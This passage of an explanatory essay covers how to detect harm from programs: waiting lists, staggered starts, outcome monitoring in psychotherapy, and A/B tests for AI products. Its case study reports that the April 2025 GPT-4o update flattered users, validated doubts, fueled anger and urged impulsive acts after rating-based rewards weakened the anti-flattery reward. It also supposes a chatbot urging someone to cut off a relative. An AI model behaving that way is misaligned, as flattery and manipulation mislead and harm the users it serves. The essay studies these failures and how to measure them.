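With a waiting list, the people who lose the draw get the program later. Staff and applicants may accept this more readily, but the comparison ends when the second group starts the program. If Cabot had given the control boys counselors after a year, McCord would have been comparing two groups of treated men in the 1970s, and would probably have found no difference between them.

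Being on a waiting list can also change how people behave. A man who knows that his therapy starts in June may put off looking for other help, and so do worse than if the clinic had never offered him a place. Lambert reports that about 65% of patients do well in therapy, compared with 35% of people on a waiting list over the same period. (These percentages seem to be converted from an average effect size rather than counted from patients.) If 45% of the people on the list would have done well if nobody had told them to wait, the benefit of therapy is 20 percentage points instead of 30. The same error could make a mildly harmful program look helpful.

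Staggered starts suit a program that every office or school will eventually adopt. The organisers decide at random who begins first. Suppose reoffending is falling by 5 points every half-year across a city, and a new program adds 3 points:

| Reoffending rate | First half-year | Second half-year | Third half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that start in the second half-year | 30% | 28% | 23% |
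| Offices that start in the third half-year | 30% | 25% | 23% |

Every office sees reoffending fall after it adopts the program. The harm is visible only in the second half-year, when the reoffending rate is 28% in offices with the program and 25% in offices without it. Once every office has adopted the program, this comparison is no longer possible, although the harm continues.

### Counting failures by rules set in advance

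Tracing everyone who left a program is expensive, but staff can get most of the benefit by tracing a random sample of them. In the earlier example, 45 of the 60 people who finished a program did well, and nobody knew what had happened to the 40 who left, so the success rate could have been anything from 45% to 85%. If the staff pick 20 of the 40 at random, find them all and learn that 5 did well, their best estimate for the whole group is 55%, with a margin of about 5 points. The sample has to be random because the 20 who are easiest to find may be doing better than the others.

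Before they see any results, staff should also write down what they will count as failure. Staff who choose the outcome afterwards can nearly always find one that looks like a success. If they track five unrelated outcomes and the program affects none of them, there is a 97% chance that its clients will do at least slightly better than the comparison group on one or more.

The measured rate of deterioration also depends on how deterioration is defined. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies, found that 6% of young people in therapy deteriorated, counting only changes too large to be measurement error. A reply, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, estimated that 19% truly got worse when changes of any size were counted. The comparison with untreated young people depended much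 less on the definition. Among them, 13% deteriorated by the strict definition and 36% by the looser one, so therapy roughly halved the rate either way.

Outsiders can apply such rules more impartially than the staff. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, police and courts recorded offences without trying to show that the counselors had succeeded. But outsiders who see only treated clients still have no untreated group to compare them with.

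### Warning therapists when a client falls behind

Researchers have tested *routine outcome monitoring* particularly often as a way to improve therapists' knowledge of their clients. Clients fill in a short questionnaire, usually before each session. Software can compare each score with the expected course for clients who began at a similar level, and warn the therapist when someone falls behind. Hannan and colleagues found that, without such warnings, therapists rarely predict which clients will deteriorate.

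In Lambert's system, clients answer the OQ-45, which takes about five minutes. A client who falls behind can answer 40 more questions about the relationship with the therapist, motivation, social support and stressful events. The therapist then gets suggestions that fit the answers. Lambert describes a therapist whose client, soon to be married, asked for his opinion on wedding gowns. He thought she was resisting talking about her fears of marriage. After the system warned him about her progress and he saw her answers about social support, he realized that her parents disapproved of her partner, and that her mother used every request for advice to raise doubts. He suggested a session with the parents, though Lambert doesn't say whether it helped.

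Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010), in *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*, pooled six trials by Lambert's group with 6,151 clients, most of them at one university counseling center. About 22% of the clients fell behind. These are the results for three of the groups they compared:

| Clients who fell behind | Number | Ended therapy worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist got no warning | 318 | 64 (20.1%) |
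| Therapist got a warning | 427 | 58 (13.6%) |
| Therapist got a warning and the extra tools | 415 | 47 (11.3%) |
| – those who stayed long enough to benefit | 217 | 12 (5.5%) |
| – the rest | 198 | 35 (17.7%) |

Lambert summarizes the benefit as a fall in deterioration from 20.1% to 5.5%. But the 20.1% includes everyone in the group without warnings, while the 5.5% leaves out nearly half of the group with warnings, and the clients left out did much worse than those included. If everyone is counted, the fall is from 20.1% to 11.3%. Survivorship can therefore inflate the results even of research meant to correct therapists' optimism. The 11.3% also relies on incomplete follow-up, because the researchers used the last score they had for clients who left without a final questionnaire.

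Another weakness of the comparison is that therapists in one of the three trials of the extra tools chose which clients got them. The other two trials had no group without feedback, because the counseling center had already been impressed enough by feedback to give it to every therapist.

A better test comes from the four trials that compared warnings alone with no warnings. Among clients who fell behind, warnings reduced distress at the end of therapy by 0.28 standard deviations, or about 6 points on the OQ-45. They also cut the odds of deterioration by 38%, with a plausible range from 2% to 60%. One of the trials assigned clients by semester instead of at random.

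Larger reviews find smaller benefits. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, combined studies of many monitoring systems, some of them not randomised. Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems*, included only randomised trials:

| | De Jong and colleagues | Rognstad and colleagues |
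|---|---|---|
| Studies in the main analysis | 58 | 30 |
| People | 21,699 | 13,807 |
| Benefit for all clients, in standard deviations | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Benefit for clients who fell behind | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.46) |

An effect size of 0.15 puts the average monitored client at about the 56th percentile of unmonitored clients. That is 3 or 4 points on the OQ-45, far less than the 14 points that count as a reliable change in one client.

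Several results were null. In Rognstad and colleagues' analysis, trials of Lambert's OQ system had an average effect of 0.08, with a range that included zero. *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment*, an earlier Cochrane review by Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues (2016), found no significant difference overall. In de Jong and colleagues' collection, only four studies followed clients after treatment ended, and together those four showed no clear effect.

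De Jong and colleagues also found no significant effect on deterioration, which averaged 4.6% with monitoring and 5.4% without. This doesn't show that monitoring fails to prevent deterioration, because researchers would need about 11,600 clients in each group to reliably detect a difference this small, more in total than all 58 studies had combined.

The average benefit may also be partly an artifact of the questionnaire. The effect was 0.19 when researchers measured outcomes with the same questionnaire therapists had been watching, but 0.08 when they used an independent one. Therapists who see a score every week may concentrate on the problems it covers, and clients may learn which answers their therapists hope to see. But many therapists ignored the reports, so the effect could be larger if they used them. Monitoring probably has a small benefit, mostly for some of the clients who fall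 behind, but the dramatic figures from Lambert's trials are a poor guide to what an ordinary clinic can expect.

### Why a warning does not identify the cause

A warning means that a client is doing worse than expected, but the expected course is based on other clients in therapy. If a therapy slows everyone's recovery, it slows the expected course as well. On the distress scale used earlier, clients who enrolled at 70 fell to 65 in a harmful program but would have fallen to 62 without it. Software trained on the program's own records would predict 65, so a client who scored 65 would not set off a warning, despite the 3 points of harm. A client who scored 72 might set off a warning even if he would have reached 75 without the program.

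Counting the clients who got worse does not show whether a program caused harm. If 6% of a clinic's young clients with depression deteriorated, the clinic might blame the therapy, although the trials suggest that 13% would have deteriorated without it.

*Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack* describes part of the Australian government's evaluation of Better Access, a national mental health scheme. This part used before-and-after records from 86,121 episodes of care by private psychologists. Clients deteriorated in roughly 10–20% of episodes, most often in the mildest cases and least often in the most severe. Therapy may do more harm to people with mild problems, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if therapy harmed nobody. The records can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no untreated people.

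With little extra work, a clinic that already uses a questionnaire could estimate how its clients would have fared without therapy, at least for a few months. It could decide at random who starts first and give the same questionnaire to people on the waiting list.

### What developers can test

An AI developer can do all this with much less effort. In a *random holdout*, the developer withholds a new feature from a random share of users. In a *staggered release*, it gives the feature to some users before others, which allows a fair comparison if the order is random. In an *A/B test*, it randomly assigns users to one of two versions. Software makes the assignment, so no counselor has to turn anyone away.

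OpenAI also has enough users for such a comparison. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If the company withheld a feature from 1% of them and compared them with an equal number who had it, each group would have 5 million people. That is enough to detect one additional bad outcome for every 18,000 people, provided the company knew who had suffered one.

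*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reports a test of this kind on an automated health service. People answered a depression questionnaire online, and the researchers randomly assigned them to receive tailored feedback, standard feedback or none. The researchers then looked for harm, including misdiagnosis, mistreatment and deterioration. After one month, 5.7% of people who received standard feedback had become more depressed, compared with 2.9% of those who received none. After six months, the standard feedback group had the lower rate, at 4.1% compared with 6.8%. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but they show why researchers should choose the length of follow-up before they see the results.

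Ordinary product tests are less able to detect harm. Many end within weeks because a developer that likes a new version wants to release it to everyone. That leaves no comparison group, as happens when people on a waiting list start treatment, and any later harm goes undetected.

People in a holdout group can also find a substitute. Suppose 6% of people would do badly without any chatbot and 10% would do badly with one. If three quarters of the people held out from one company's chatbot use a similar one from a rival, 9% of the holdout group will do badly. The company will measure a harm of one percentage point when the true harm is four.

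Comparing two versions of a chatbot can't reveal a harm that both cause. If 10% of people do badly with the old version, 9% with the new one and 6% with no chatbot, the comparison will favor the new version even though it is worse than no chatbot. A company could make many such improvements without learning that its product does harm.

Tests that record only users' outcomes also miss effects on other people. If a chatbot encourages a woman to stop speaking to her brother, the data won't show how this affects him. A tool can also help its users by harming others' chances. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half of them get an AI tool that improves applications. The 100 people with the tool get 60 of the jobs and the others get 40, so the tool seems to raise the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. But if all 200 had the tool, there would still be only 100 jobs,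 so their average chance of getting one would not rise. A developer could study such effects by randomly assigning whole towns or schools and measuring everyone in them, but this would require many towns or schools.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them. It trained the model with several reward signals, scores that make certain kinds of reply more or less likely.

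The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse.

Before release, the company put the model through several checks:

- Automated tests of skills such as math and coding, and of personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
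- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests that could block a release tracked sycophancy.
- A/B tests with a small number of users compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the new model.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behavior felt slightly off.

A few testers were uneasy about an OpenAI model that had good test results. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

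OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

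The A/B tests had a comparison group, and random assignment would have accounted for regression to the mean and natural recovery. But the tests measured whether people liked the model, not whether it was good for them. Ratings were a surrogate outcome, like the premature heartbeats in the heart-drug trial, so a larger test would only have measured the ratings more precisely.

The uneasy testers did better than the experiment, although they had no comparison group for users' outcomes. They were judging the model's behavior, which they could observe directly, not its effect on users' lives. Such a warning deserves less weight if testers often object to updates that turn out well, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they do. Some testers were also more concerned about tone and style than about flattery.

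OpenAI withdrew the update because of how the model behaved. It published no figures on whether people using the update fared worse than people using the old version, so the episode does not show how much harm the update did. Lasting effects on most users were probably small, because they were exposed for only a few days.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to have some users test updates early and give direct feedback. These changes address the mistake it made. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation, but it can still miss harm. The Cambridge-Somerville men were satisfied with their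 counselors thirty years later, although they had fared worse than the control group.

### Trials that last longer

Developers sometimes help study how their products affect people. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of the psychosocial effects of chatbots. It is unclear whether, by October 2026, any developer had published randomised evidence covering a year or more. The Replika and LearnLM experiments were much shorter.

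A developer that wanted such evidence could begin with a trial of a new feature, such as a daily check-in for lonely users. The trial would have to start before release, while nobody depended on the feature yet. The developer could recruit volunteers who agreed to random assignment, give half of them the feature at once and make the others wait two years. An outside team could ask both groups about their friendships, work and health, and pay people to answer even if they had stopped using the product. With permission, it could also ask a friend or relative of each volunteer. About 2,300 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of a serious outcome from 1% to 2%.
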